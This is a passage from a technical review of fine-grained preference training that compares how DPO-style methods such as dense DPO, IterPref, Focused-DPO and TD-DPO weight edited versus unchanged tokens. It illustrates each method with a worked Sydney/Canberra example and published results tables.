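Here $y^w$ is the revised response, $y^l$ is the original, and $w_t$ and $v_t$ are the weights on their respective tokens. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1. An edit alignment gives a reason to use unequal weights, such as a larger weight for "Sydney" than for "city".

Each token's coefficient is its weight times $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$, the factor that all tokens share in plain DPO, with a minus sign for tokens in the original response. At the start of training $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5, so with $\beta$ at 0.1, a weight of 2 on "Sydney" gives a coefficient of −0.1, and a weight of 1 on "city" gives −0.05. The shared factor shrinks as training raises the revision's probability relative to the original's, so the penalty on "Sydney" shrinks too, without the filter that FIGA needs to limit it.

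One can also change the data instead of the loss. If two responses differ in only one phrase, most of the contrast between them comes from that phrase, however the tokens are weighted.

### Dense DPO on corrected image descriptions

*RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used both ideas. Its model, Muffin, answers questions about images and often describes things that are not there. Annotators corrected the false segments in about 1,400 of Muffin's responses and left the other text unchanged. The responses averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments, most often about objects (41.2%), positions (20.3%) or numbers (16.5%). The researchers preferred corrections to rankings because two independently written descriptions also differ in wording and superficial habits, which a model may learn instead of accuracy.

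Their "dense" DPO replaces the log-probability of a response with a weighted average:

$$\frac{1}{N}\Big[\sum_{\text{unchanged}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})+\gamma\sum_{\text{corrected}}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big],\qquad N=n_u+\gamma n_c$$

where $n_u$ and $n_c$ count the unchanged and corrected tokens. The same rule applies to both responses in the pair. The researchers set $\gamma$ to 5, and they divide by $N$ so that longer responses do not get higher scores.

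In the Sydney pair, each version has eight unchanged tokens and three changed ones, so $N$ is 8 + 3 × 5 = 23. The changed tokens have 15/23 of the weight, or 65%, compared with 27% in plain DPO. But the normaliser makes every weight smaller, so each changed token has a weight of 5/23, or 0.22, compared with 1 in plain DPO.

The table gives the percentage of responses with errors, as judged by people. MHumanEval has 146 prompts, and MMHal-Bench has 96.

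| Training | MHumanEval, any error | Objects | Positions | Numbers | MMHal-Bench, any error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin, no further training | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 | 68.8 |
| Fine-tuning on image questions only | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 | 58.3 |
| Plain DPO on the corrections | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 | 54.2 |
| Dense DPO on the corrections | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 52.1 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that dense DPO makes better use of the corrections, but the difference on MHumanEval is three responses out of 146. Dense DPO had six fewer responses with position errors and four more with number errors. Its two-response lead on MMHal-Bench adds little independent support, because 96 of MHumanEval's prompts come from that benchmark. If the plain version ran without the normaliser, the two versions also differed in the overall size of their updates.

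The corrections reduced errors more than the weights did. After the fine-tuning on image questions, 95 of the 146 responses contained an error. Plain DPO on the corrections reduced that to 84, and adding the weights reduced it to 81. The researchers also found that 200 corrections worked about as well as roughly 2,200 ordinary rankings, although another team had collected those rankings for a different model.

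### IterPref masks only the failing program

Code suits this kind of training because tests can show whether a correction worked. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IterPref* (also titled *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment*), had GPT-4o write programming tasks, solutions and tests. At first, 36.7% of the solutions passed. GPT-4o then used the error messages to revise the failures up to five times, which raised the share to 67.5%. The version that passed became the preferred program, and a randomly chosen earlier version became the rejected one. Filtering out changes to comments, formatting or variable names left 59,302 pairs.

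A program compares the two versions line by line and collects the lines of the rejected version that have no match, $D^-$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_{t}d_t(y^w)-\beta\sum_{t\in D^-}d_t(y^l)\Big)$$

The mask applies only to the rejected program. Every token of the correct program keeps a weight of 1, so that the model learns the whole function.

This is a line diff, so it marks whole lines as changed. In the paper's example, a function divides by `len(ages)` instead of `len(ages) - 1`. The error is the missing subtraction, but the loss penalises the whole line, including the correct sum of squares before it. The Sydney answer is a single line, so the loss on it would be plain DPO.

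The next table shows the average of nine scores from tests of short functions, library use and competition problems. RPO is DPO plus ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred program.

| Model | Before | DPO | RPO | IterPref with DPO | IterPref with RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.6 | 48.8 | 49.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 49.3 | 47.0 | 46.0 | 52.5 | 52.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.9 | – | 42.7 | – | 56.3 |
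| StarCoder2-15B | – | – | 30.9 | – | 43.7 |

Training on the pairs raised models' averages only with the mask, and then it did so for all three models that have a score from before training. The ablations on four of the scores suggest that edit weights play a smaller role than this result implies. All rows except the first two use RPO.

| Training | CodeQwen1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B |
|---|---|---|
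| None | 77.7 | 63.6 |
| Fine-tuning on the correct programs alone | 80.8 | 80.4 |
| Mask on half of each batch, none on the rest | 78.8 | 77.9 |
| Mask widened by one or two lines on each side | 78.8 | 79.5 |
| IterPref | 82.1 | 81.9 |

Fine-tuning on only the correct programs produces most of the gain. Penalising the changed lines adds another 1.3 and 1.5 points. The mask mainly prevents the rejected program from doing harm, and extending it by even one or two lines of context makes the result worse than fine-tuning alone.

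The researchers also masked both programs so that only the changed lines counted toward the loss, and the model could no longer write usable code. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute this to training on fragments without the full correct program. But the model still reads the masked tokens as context, and FIGA works with changed tokens alone. A likelier cause may be that DPO rewards only the difference between the two programs' summed log-probability ratios, so training can make the changed lines less probable in both. The mask also removes the ordinary code from the loss, which would have limited how far the model drifted.

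### Focused-DPO raises the weight of the middle

*Focused-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) selects pairs of programs that look like the before and after versions of an edit, although nobody edited them. The model being trained writes ten solutions to each task, along with tests. An algorithm modelled on PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, scores solutions and tests together, so a solution scores well if it passes tests that other high-scoring solutions pass. The researchers then pair correct and incorrect solutions that differ greatly in score but share a long beginning and a long ending.

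The error-prone point is the part that differs between the two responses, after their shared beginning and before their shared ending. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct continued from the shared beginning and the correct middle, 90.0% of its programs passed, compared with 3.2% when the middle was incorrect. The beginning and ending by themselves had almost no correlation with correctness.

The middle gets a weight of 2 in both programs. The ending counts in the correct program but not in the incorrect one, and the shared beginning cancels, which leaves

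$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[2\sum_{\text{middle}}d_t(y^w)-2\sum_{\text{middle}}d_t(y^l)+\sum_{\text{ending}}d_t(y^w)\Big]\Big)$$

In the Sydney pair, the middles are "Canberra , an inland" and "Sydney , a coastal". The comma they share also gets the double weight, because the method does not align tokens within the middles.

Across five models, Focused-DPO matched or beat plain DPO, fine-tuning and a token-level variant of DPO in every comparison. It raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems, from 31.2% to 33.9%, while plain DPO lowered it to 31.0%. The 42.86% relative gain highlighted in the paper is a rise from 3.4% to 4.8% on the hardest problems.

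The ablations use the same model. The figures below are averages calculated from the published scores on HumanEval, MBPP and their stricter versions, all tests of short Python functions.

| Variant | Average |
|---|---|
| No further training | 82.5 |
| Plain DPO | 84.0 |
| Middle weighted 1, ending dropped from the incorrect program | 84.7 |
| Middle weighted 2 (Focused-DPO) | 85.3 |
| Middle weighted 3 | 85.0 |
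| Middle weighted 5 | 79.3 |
| Middle weighted 2, ending penalised as well | 84.6 |
| Middle weighted 2, changed text located by a git diff | 84.6 |

Doubling the weight adds less than a point, and a weight of 5 leaves the model worse than it was before training. RLHF-V used a weight of 5 without such damage, but it divides by $N$. Focused-DPO does not normalise, so a weight of 5 makes the initial gradient on the middle five times as large, instead of only increasing the middle's weight relative to the other tokens.

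A diff, which can locate several separate changes, did slightly worse than marking everything between the responses' shared beginning and end. This gives no sign that more precise alignment helps here, though the gaps are too small, with only one score per variant, to show that it hurts.

Plain DPO raised the average on Focused-DPO's pairs but not on IterPref's. One possible reason is that the model wrote both programs in each Focused-DPO pair, whereas GPT-4o wrote those in IterPref's.

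### Chains of small rewrites

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) relies on the response pairs to localise each edit and puts no weights in the loss. Llama-3.1-8B answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, encyclopedia pages and research papers. Annotators marked the spans they liked or disliked and chose reasons from a list, such as a factual error or needless repetition. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked spans and 0.5 liked spans per response.

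The same Llama model then received its response, all the feedback and the source document. It rewrote the disliked spans one at a time, from left to right, producing a full new version at each step. A check based on Levenshtein distance rejected any chain in which a step made several separate edits. Each version and the next one formed a preference pair, so 277 responses yielded 1,303 pairs.

Suppose an annotator dislikes "Sydney" and "a coastal city" in the worked example. The chain could be:

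1. "The capital of Australia is Sydney , a coastal city ."
2. "The capital of Australia is Canberra , a coastal city ."
3. "The capital of Australia is Canberra , an inland city ."

The first pair isolates the wrong name, and the second isolates the description. But the middle version, which counts as the better text in the first pair, introduces a falsehood, since Sydney is on the coast and Canberra isn't. The instructions allow the model to adjust the surrounding words, which may avoid this. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be inconsistent and perhaps worse than the ones before them.

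People and an automatic judge compared the results of training Llama-3.1-8B on several kinds of pair. The scores are Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, people | Elo, automatic judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Fine-tuning on the final rewrites | – | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two responses, ranked by people | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
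| Original and version after the first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Adjacent versions, sampled down | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| Adjacent versions, all | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Adjacent versions beat ordinary rankings by 169 points with human judges, which corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. Marking spans took annotators only 9% longer than ranking alone (455 seconds per pair of responses against 419). The comparison is not perfectly matched, because the researchers chose the loss separately for each kind of data. They used DPO for the rankings and APO-down, a relative of DPO suited to contrasting revisions, for everything else, partly because plain DPO could break down on the adjacent versions.

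The chain has no clear advantage over full rewrites. It leads by 22 points with people and 12 with the automatic judge, both well within the margin of error. With equal numbers of pairs, people rated the chain slightly higher and the automatic judge rated it slightly lower. Having a response that a model has rewritten using human feedback seems to be what matters, and splitting the rewrite into small steps adds little that this experiment could detect.

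Small edits can hurt training if they all occur in the same place. Training on pairs that contain only the first edit led to a score 167 points lower from the automatic judge than training on an equal number of pairs drawn from the whole chain. The edits in both sets are similar in size, but the first-edit pairs never correct anything beyond the first disliked span.

### Weights and close pairs in the same experiment

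In *TD-DPO*, Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) vary the weights and the closeness of the pairs separately, which none of the experiments above does. They train models to play the therapist in exercises for autistic children, where a model tends to praise a child's wrong answer or follow the child off the topic. GPT-4.1 edits the model's reply as little as possible, either to remove such a fault or to introduce one. After an expert reviewed the resulting pairs, 912 remained for training and 182 for testing.

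Their loss finds the longest stretch of text both replies share, then repeats the search on the remaining text. In the rejected reply, shared tokens get a weight of 0.5 and the others get 2. Every token in the preferred reply gets a weight of 1. The table shows the weights each loss would give the Sydney pair.

| Loss | "Canberra", "an", "inland" | Rest of the revision | "Sydney", "a", "coastal" | Rest of the original |
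|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RLHF-V | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| IterPref | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (0 if it compared tokens instead of lines) |
| Focused-DPO | 2 | 1 (comma 2) | 2 | 1 before "Sydney", 2 on the comma, 0 on "city ." |
| TD-DPO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

To test the pairs, Lai and colleagues made a second set of pairs without telling GPT-4.1 to keep its changes small. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on each set, with and without the token weights, and measured the percentage of replies that avoided the fault, as judged by GPT-4.1.

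| | Ordinary rewrites | Minimal rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 84.07 | 86.81 |
| TD-DPO weights | 87.91 | 92.31 |

Asking for minimal rewrites gained 2.7 points under plain DPO, and adding the weights to ordinary rewrites gained 3.8. Doing both gained 8.2, slightly more than the sum, so the two do not seem to be substitutes. The test had 182 replies, so these gains amount to 5, 7 and 15 replies, and the apparent extra gain from combining them is only 3 replies.

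The weights helped two other models more. Under the same judge, TD-DPO beat plain DPO by about ten points on Llama3-Chinese-8B and nine on Yi-1.5-9B. A human expert found similar gaps. On Qwen2.5-7B, the expert found a gap of 5 points, but the gap was 1.7 points under a second automatic judge.

The replies are only 13 to 17 characters long on average, and the "minimal" training pairs have an average similarity of 37% by edit distance, so a large part of each rejected reply counts as changed and gets a weight of 2. Some of the gain could therefore come from penalising rejected replies more heavily overall, rather than from targeting the edits. A run that gives every token in the rejected replies a weight of 2 would separate the two explanations.

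Moderate weights gave the best results. The score fell when the changed tokens had larger weights or the shared tokens had weights near 0. The researchers suggest that the shared tokens keep training stable, and they report that a version with those tokens' weights set to 0 in both replies gave consistent results.

### Weights that do not come from a diff

Close pairs may also need a different kind of support. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, train models to extract labelled facts from text as structured records. They make rejected records by swapping one label for another that the model often confuses with it, or by adding, removing or relinking a single entry. To the plain DPO loss they add

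$$\lambda\cdot\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t\in G}-\log\pi_\theta(y^w_t\mid x,y^w_{<t})$$

where $G$ is the set of tokens in the preferred record whose current probability lies below a threshold. These tokens get ordinary fine-tuning, whether or not they differ from the rejected record. If "Canberra" has a probability of 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, it receives this extra push until it passes 0.5.

On clinical messages, plain DPO lowered the accuracy of the main labels for four of six models, compared with fine-tuning alone. The added term raised it for all six, by 1.3 to 6.6 points, averaged over three runs. On scientific text, plain DPO did less harm, but the added term again did better on the labels and on the links between entries. None of the other methods compared used edit weights, so these results do not show whether the added term or edit weights work better for close pairs.

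Other methods from 2026 also weight tokens, but without aligning the two responses. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) counts how often each token occurs in the training responses and gives it a fixed weight of 0 or 1. That would probably remove "a" and the comma from the Sydney pair, but a frequency count can't distinguish "Sydney" from "Australia".

*GAW-PO* (2026) derives its weights from gradients. In its examples, the largest weights fall near the point where a rejected response goes wrong, and the tokens that only complete the error get small ones. The word "acid" gets a low weight where it is correct and a high weight where it is wrong. A rule that behaved this way on the Sydney answer would give "Sydney" a large weight and "a" a small one, which none of the edit weights above can do. But the examples cover only three responses, so they don't show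 how often the pattern holds.

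## What do these methods do with the text a revision left unchanged?

An edit alignment gives every unchanged token the same neutral label, but a reviser can leave a word alone for several reasons. They may have checked and approved it, found it clumsy but not worth changing, or never looked at it closely. In the Sydney answer, the reviser kept "city" and the comma before the description. Perhaps they thought a description of the capital belonged in the answer, or perhaps they would have preferred "The capital of Australia is Canberra ." but had been told to change as little as possible.

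How the data were collected affects which reading is more plausible. Guo and colleagues told ChatGPT to keep the edit distance low, so it may have kept words that it would not have generated itself. Yao and colleagues gave no instructions to the doctors and scribes who corrected their notes, so a hurried scribe may have let an awkward phrase stand. Yao and colleagues still treat the remaining words as verified by the user. Yu and colleagues had annotators correct false statements about images, which suggests that the annotators checked the unchanged text for truth but not for style or relevance.

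The methods give unchanged text quite different numbers.

| Method | Unchanged token in the original | Unchanged token in the revision |
|---|---|---|
| FIGA | weight 0 | weight 0 |
| SALT | weight 1, training raises its probability | weight 1, training raises its probability |
| TLCR | target 0.5, equivalent to a reward of 0 | target 0.5, equivalent to a reward of 0 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | +1 for each segment without a marked error | not used for these rewards |
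| Dense DPO | weight 1 before normalisation, training lowers its probability | weight 1 before normalisation, training raises its probability |

FIGA leaves unchanged text out of the loss, while SALT and Fine-Grained RLHF treat it as good. TLCR trains its reward model to score it as neutral. Dense DPO raises the probability of an unchanged word in one version and lowers it in the other, and the two effects sometimes cancel.

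### FIGA's evidence for ignoring unchanged text

FIGA gives each unchanged token in the revision a constant weight, γ. Guo and colleagues compared γ = 0 with γ = 0.3. In the Sydney pair, γ = 0.3 gives the eight unchanged tokens a combined weight of 2.4, compared with 3 for "Canberra", "an" and "inland". Nearly half of the positive weight would go to words the model had already written.

| Measure | γ = 0 | γ = 0.3 |
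|---|---|---|
| Reward score, times ten | 46.2 | 45.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 40.8 | 41.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 42.0 | 32.2 |
| CrowS-Pairs (social bias, 100 minus the score) | 38.8 | 39.9 |
| WinoGender (gender bias) | 59.6 | 56.0 |
| ChatGPT's marks, first set of prompts | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| ChatGPT's marks, second set of prompts | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| Average | 34.9 | 33.0 |

TruthfulQA accounts for about three quarters of the fall in the average. The average of the other six measures drops only from 33.7 to 33.2. Most of that drop comes from WinoGender, and two measures improve. The paper's appendix also lists a second set of scores, labeled with the same three constants as the full method, with a WinoGender score of 57.1. If the label is correct, the WinoGender score can change by 2.5 points without any change to the method.

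The drop on TruthfulQA looks real, because another non-zero value of γ gave 30.8. But the test as used here only checks whether the model gives the true answer a higher probability than the other options, not what the model writes. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this score to 22.0, and raising γ makes FIGA's loss more like ordinary fine-tuning, so the two results are consistent, though neither explains why imitating more of the text should hurt on this test. The evidence for ignoring unchanged text is therefore narrow, and ChatGPT's scores for written answers barely differ between the two settings.

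### Training on unchanged text in both versions

SALT raises the probability of unchanged tokens in both the original and the revision. In the Sydney pair, the five opening words have the same context in both versions, so training raises their probability twice in that context. It raises the probability of "city" once after "Canberra , an inland" and once after "Sydney , a coastal". The second case teaches the model to continue fluently after a mistake, which probably does little harm as long as the penalty on "Sydney" makes the mistake rarer.

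About 6% of the tokens changed in the edited medical notes, so unchanged tokens outnumber changed ones by roughly 15 to 1. This imbalance matters less than it seems, because likelihood training barely raises the logit of a token that is already probable. If "city" has a probability of 0.95, a weight of 1 raises its logit by only 0.05.

On a model's own text, these pushes would even cancel on average if nobody had edited anything. Suppose the model gives "city" a probability of 0.6 in some context and samples accordingly. It writes "city" 60% of the time, and training on that text raises the logit by 0.4. The other 40% of the time it writes something else, and training on that lowers the logit of "city" by 0.6. The average is

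$$0.6\times 0.4-0.4\times 0.6=0$$

Training a model on everything it writes therefore has no effect on average at first, though with one fixed response per prompt, repeated training makes the model more confident in whichever words it happened to sample. Unchanged text is different because the reviser has removed the parts they objected to. Training on what remains favours words that revisers tend to leave alone, which is what SALT can learn from the original's unchanged tokens.

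Yao and colleagues counted how many of the words shared by the original and edited summaries appeared in new summaries. SALT produced 3% more of these words, and 3% more of the shared medical terms, than likelihood training on the edited summaries. Training only on the model's own summaries, with likelihood for the unchanged words and a penalty for the removed ones, produced 2% fewer of each. These differences are small. The researchers also did not test SALT without the loss on unchanged tokens, so the figures don't separate the effect of that loss from the effect of the penalty.

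### Unchanged text as a label for a reward model

TLCR trains its discriminator on neutral tokens as well as positive and negative ones. Suppose a word in a given context is positive 1% of the time, negative 3% and neutral 96%. With a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens, the word's reward settles at −0.02. If training skipped neutral tokens, the discriminator would train on three negative labels for every positive one, and the reward would be −0.5. Ordinary words would then get large rewards or penalties based on the few edits that involved them.

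The neutral label prevents this, but it can't record approval, because a word that every reviser checked and liked gets the same reward of 0 as one that nobody considered. *TLCR* describes a reward of 0 as reflecting an ambiguous contribution.

Fine-Grained RLHF rewards text that annotators left unmarked. This is easier to justify than rewarding text that a reviser left unchanged, because the annotators had to look for every error. They did not fact-check irrelevant spans, however, so a sentence with a relevance mark and no factual mark could be true or false. Wu and colleagues left such sentences out of the fact model's training instead of counting them as correct. An edit alignment doesn't show which text the reviser checked, so unchecked text can't be excluded in the same way.

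Even careful annotators were inconsistent about which text they left unmarked. Wu and colleagues examined 20 sub-sentences where the relevance model's prediction differed from the human label, and all of them contained background information related to the question. Annotators had marked such information as irrelevant in some cases and left it unmarked in others. For program repair, BoostAPR avoids this inconsistency by giving unchanged context lines no reward.

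### Averaged rewards when the lengths differ

Xu and colleagues assign no label to unchanged tokens, because they expect them to drop out of the loss. Their reward model scores each response by its average token reward, and training raises the revision's average relative to the original's. Write $T_w$ for the length of the revision and $T_l$ for the length of the original. If an unchanged token has the same reward $r_t$ in both versions, it contributes

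$$\left(\frac{1}{T_w}-\frac{1}{T_l}\right)r_t$$

to the difference between the averages. This is zero for every value of $r_t$ only if the two texts are equally long.

Suppose the original has 100 tokens and the revision has 120. They share 95 tokens, whose mean reward is 0.5. The part that remains is

$$\left(\frac{1}{120}-\frac{1}{100}\right)\times 95\times 0.5\approx-0.079$$

Training can reduce the loss by lowering the rewards of the shared tokens, which brings this term closer to zero. Whether training raises or lowers these rewards depends only on the lengths. With a mean reward of −0.5, the term would be +0.079, and training would still lower the rewards, making the term larger.

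The coefficients show how much of the training signal goes to each group of tokens.

| Tokens | Number | Coefficient of each reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added or substituted in the revision | 25 | +0.0083 | +0.208 |
| Unchanged | 95 | −0.0017 | −0.158 |
| Deleted or substituted in the original | 5 | −0.0100 | −0.050 |

Each unchanged token gets a push one fifth as strong as each new token does, but there are so many unchanged tokens that they receive about three quarters of the total downward push. If the revision is shorter than the original, the signs for unchanged tokens reverse and their rewards rise.

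Claude-2's revisions were often longer than the original responses. If each word counts as one token, then in the revision that grew from 98 to 129 words, training would push each unchanged word down 32% as strongly as it pushes each new word up. In the revision that grew from 89 to 138 words, the figure would be 55%.

Xu and colleagues simplify the loss to the changed tokens by assuming that both versions have the same length and that the unchanged tokens get the same rewards in each. The Sydney pair meets the first assumption, since both versions have eleven tokens, but it can still violate the second. A token's reward can depend on the preceding text, so "city" can score differently after "Sydney , a coastal" than after "Canberra , an inland". The loss encourages this difference because it raises the reward of "city" in the revision by as much as that of "Canberra" and lowers the reward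 of "city" in the original by as much as that of "Sydney". A reward model could therefore fit such pairs by giving lower rewards to every token after an error. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that their reward allocation works.

### What cancels in DPO

Each token in "The capital of Australia is" has the same context in both versions, so it has the same log-ratio in both. Plain DPO adds up the log-ratios in each version and subtracts one sum from the other, so these tokens cancel exactly and get no gradient of their own. Because DPO sums the log-ratios instead of averaging them, the tokens cancel even if the versions differ in length.

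The first changed token also follows the same context in both versions. Raising "Canberra" moves the logits in the direction $e_{\text{Canberra}}-\pi_t$, and lowering "Sydney" moves them in the direction $-(e_{\text{Sydney}}-\pi_t)$. The sum is

$$e_{\text{Canberra}}-e_{\text{Sydney}}$$

so DPO raises one logit, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the rest of the vocabulary alone.

After the first edit, the contexts differ, so identical tokens no longer cancel exactly. DPO makes "city" more likely after "Canberra , an inland" and less likely after "Sydney , a coastal", although the word is fine in both places. Yao and colleagues' objection that DPO penalises words the editor kept therefore applies only to words after the first edit. The earlier that edit comes, the more unchanged text DPO penalises in the original response.

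Token weights can keep the shared opening of the two responses from canceling out. An opening token's net weight is its weight in the revision minus its weight in the original. TD-DPO uses weights of 1 and 0.5, so it raises the probability of the opening words at half strength. *IterPref* would raise them at full strength if it compared tokens instead of lines. Both losses therefore partly train the model to imitate unchanged text.

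The normaliser in RLHF-V's dense DPO can have the same effect or the opposite one. In the Sydney pair it is 23 for both versions, so the opening words still cancel. But suppose the reviser instead adds ", an inland city" to the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra ." All 7 tokens of the original are unchanged, so its normaliser is 7. The revision has the same 7 plus 4 new ones, which count five times each, for a total of 27. The net weight on each of the six words before the addition is

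$$\frac{1}{27}-\frac{1}{7}\approx-0.106$$

while each added token has a weight of 5/27, or 0.185. Dense DPO would lower the probability of "Canberra", the right answer, more than half as strongly as it raises "inland". Plain DPO would leave "Canberra" alone.

The effect was probably small in Yu and colleagues' data, where annotators corrected short segments in responses of about 64 words. For a pair with 58 unchanged tokens, 6 changed tokens in the original and 8 in the revision, the push on an opening word is about 2% of the push on a changed token in the revision. The effect grows when revisions mostly add or mostly delete text.

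### Why the revised response can lose probability

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) recounts an observation that DPO may become less accurate when trained on pairs with a small edit distance. It also cites an analysis in which DPO's gradients lower the probability of the rejected response disproportionately more than they raise that of the preferred one.

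The identical tokens after the first edit offer one explanation. Suppose the model gives "city" a probability of 0.9 after "Canberra , an inland" and 0.6 after "Sydney , a coastal". Apart from the factor common to all tokens, DPO raises the logit of "city" by 0.1 in the first context and lowers it by 0.4 in the second. The contexts are similar and the model uses the same parameters for both, so some of the second push carries over to the first. If a fraction $c$ carries over, the logit after "Canberra , an inland" changes by

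$$0.1-0.4c$$

and it falls once $c$ exceeds a quarter. The revised response then becomes less likely at that token even though DPO prefers it. (This ignores the effect on other words' logits.) If "city" had been more probable in the original's context than in the revision's, the sum would have stayed positive for any $c$ up to 1.

Unchanged text should therefore lose the most when it follows naturally from the correction but poorly from the error. This happens often in arithmetic. For example, if a solution says "7 × 8 = 54, plus 4 gives 60" and the reviser changes only 54 to 56, the unchanged "60" is much easier to predict after the correction.

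DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024 with their Smaug models, addresses this problem. According to *New Desiderata*, it adds a factor to the DPO loss that is meant to keep log-likelihoods high on such pairs. One simple term with this purpose is

$$\lambda\max\Big(0,\,-\sum_t d_t(y^w)\Big)$$

where $d_t$ is the log-ratio to the reference model, as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. The term is zero as long as the revised response is at least as probable as it was under the reference model. If it becomes less probable, the term raises all its tokens, including the unchanged ones. FIGA's γ, by contrast, applies throughout training.

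A term like this protects only the total log-probability. If the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the total rises by 1.10. Three unchanged tokens could then each fall from 0.9 to 0.65, lowering the total by 0.98, without triggering the term.

Yao and colleagues' comparison on GPT-2 shows that training on a revision can also make the original more probable. They measured how often training raised the probability of the edited summary more than that of the original, using held-out pairs. This happened for 59.1% of pairs with SALT, 48.4% or 53.2% with DPO, depending on β, and only 36.8% with likelihood training on the edited summaries alone. Shared words would explain why both versions become more probable, but not why the original usually gained more under likelihood training. The measure itself may be responsible, because the printed formula subtracts probabilities instead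 of their logarithms, which favours whichever summary was more probable to begin with.

### A reward of zero still leaves an advantage

Guo and colleagues describe FIGA's weights as a simplified advantage function. In those terms, a weight of 0 means that an unchanged token was neither better nor worse than expected. A reward of 0 in PPO doesn't mean this, because the advantage also includes later rewards.

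Suppose the only non-zero reward in the Sydney answer is −1 on "Sydney". Assume also that there is no KL penalty, the discount $\gamma$ is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and the value model predicts 0 everywhere, as an untrained one might. The advantage is then −1 on "Sydney" and shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with each step back, so "is" gets −0.95 and "The", five steps back, gets −0.77. Training therefore lowers the probability of all five correct opening words, and it pushes "is" down almost as strongly as "Sydney".

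With an accurate value model, each token is compared with the reward expected before it. Suppose the language model always writes the same five words, then "Sydney" 70% of the time, for a reward of −1, and "Canberra" 30% of the time, for a reward of 0. The expected reward before the sixth token is −0.7. If the value model predicts this, "Sydney" is 0.3 worse than expected and "Canberra" is 0.7 better.

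| Token | "Sydney" sampled, value model predicts 0 | "Sydney" sampled, accurate value model | "Canberra" sampled, accurate value model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | −0.77 | −0.23 | +0.54 |
| capital | −0.81 | −0.24 | +0.57 |
| of | −0.86 | −0.26 | +0.60 |
| Australia | −0.90 | −0.27 | +0.63 |
| is | −0.95 | −0.29 | +0.67 |
| Sydney or Canberra | −1.00 | −0.30 | +0.70 |

With the accurate value model, a response that names Sydney still lowers the probability of the opening words, but one that names Canberra raises it by more. The two effects cancel when weighted by how often each response occurs. Without the value model's prediction, the "Canberra" responses have advantages of 0, so nothing offsets the penalty and the average advantage of "is" would be −0.67.

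The words after "Sydney" have an advantage of 0 in this example, because a word's advantage counts only the rewards from that word onward. A single PPO penalty therefore spreads to the unchanged words before the error but not to those after it. In DPO, the terms for the earlier words cancel, and the loss penalises the later ones.

### What holds unchanged text in place

A token's probability can change even if its weight is 0, because the same parameters produce every token. Lowering the probability of "Sydney" after "The capital of Australia is" may also lower it after "The Opera House is in", where "Sydney" is correct. In FIGA's run without the filter, the loss also covered only changed tokens, yet the model lost much of its general knowledge.

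In PPO, the KL penalty resists such changes at every sampled token. TLCR uses a coefficient of 0.1. If training has lowered "is" from 0.95 to 0.80, writing the word earns a bonus of

$$-0.1\times\log\frac{0.80}{0.95}\approx 0.017$$

The KL penalty is weak protection against an advantage of −0.95. The token's probability would have to fall by a factor of about 13,000 before the KL bonus on that token alone matched the advantage in size. The penalty can limit slow drift over many updates, but the value model has to prevent the large mistakes. Xu and colleagues' printed reward vector contains only token rewards, although their code may well include a KL term.

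DPO also has a reference model, but it doesn't protect the unchanged opening in this way. The reference probabilities enter the loss through log-ratios, and the log-ratios for the opening words cancel. If updates elsewhere make "The capital of Australia is" less likely, the loss for this pair doesn't change, so it doesn't correct the drop.

Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on a set of short questions about images was 80.0% after fine-tuning on image questions and did not change after either plain or dense DPO. On longer tasks that GPT-4 scored, the final model did better than Muffin, the original model, on conversation (93.1 versus 89.3) but worse on detailed description (75.3 versus 79.7) and complex reasoning (91.6 versus 97.7). The researchers call the results comparable to the original model's. The comparison covers all of the training, so DPO may not have caused the declines.

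Imitation terms preserve unchanged text more directly, because they raise its probability. SALT applies one to the unchanged tokens in both versions, and also replays older examples to keep their probability high. RLMEC imitates corrected solutions, including their unchanged tokens at a reduced weight, and its accuracy on school mathematics fell sharply without that imitation.

FIGA has no KL penalty, and with γ at 0 it has no imitation term for unchanged text either. Leaving both out did no visible damage when the filter was on. The general knowledge score rose slightly, from 39.2 to 40.8, and only the score on one of the bias tests did not improve. There may have been little drift to prevent, because the filter limits the penalties and the revisions stay close to what the model would write anyway.

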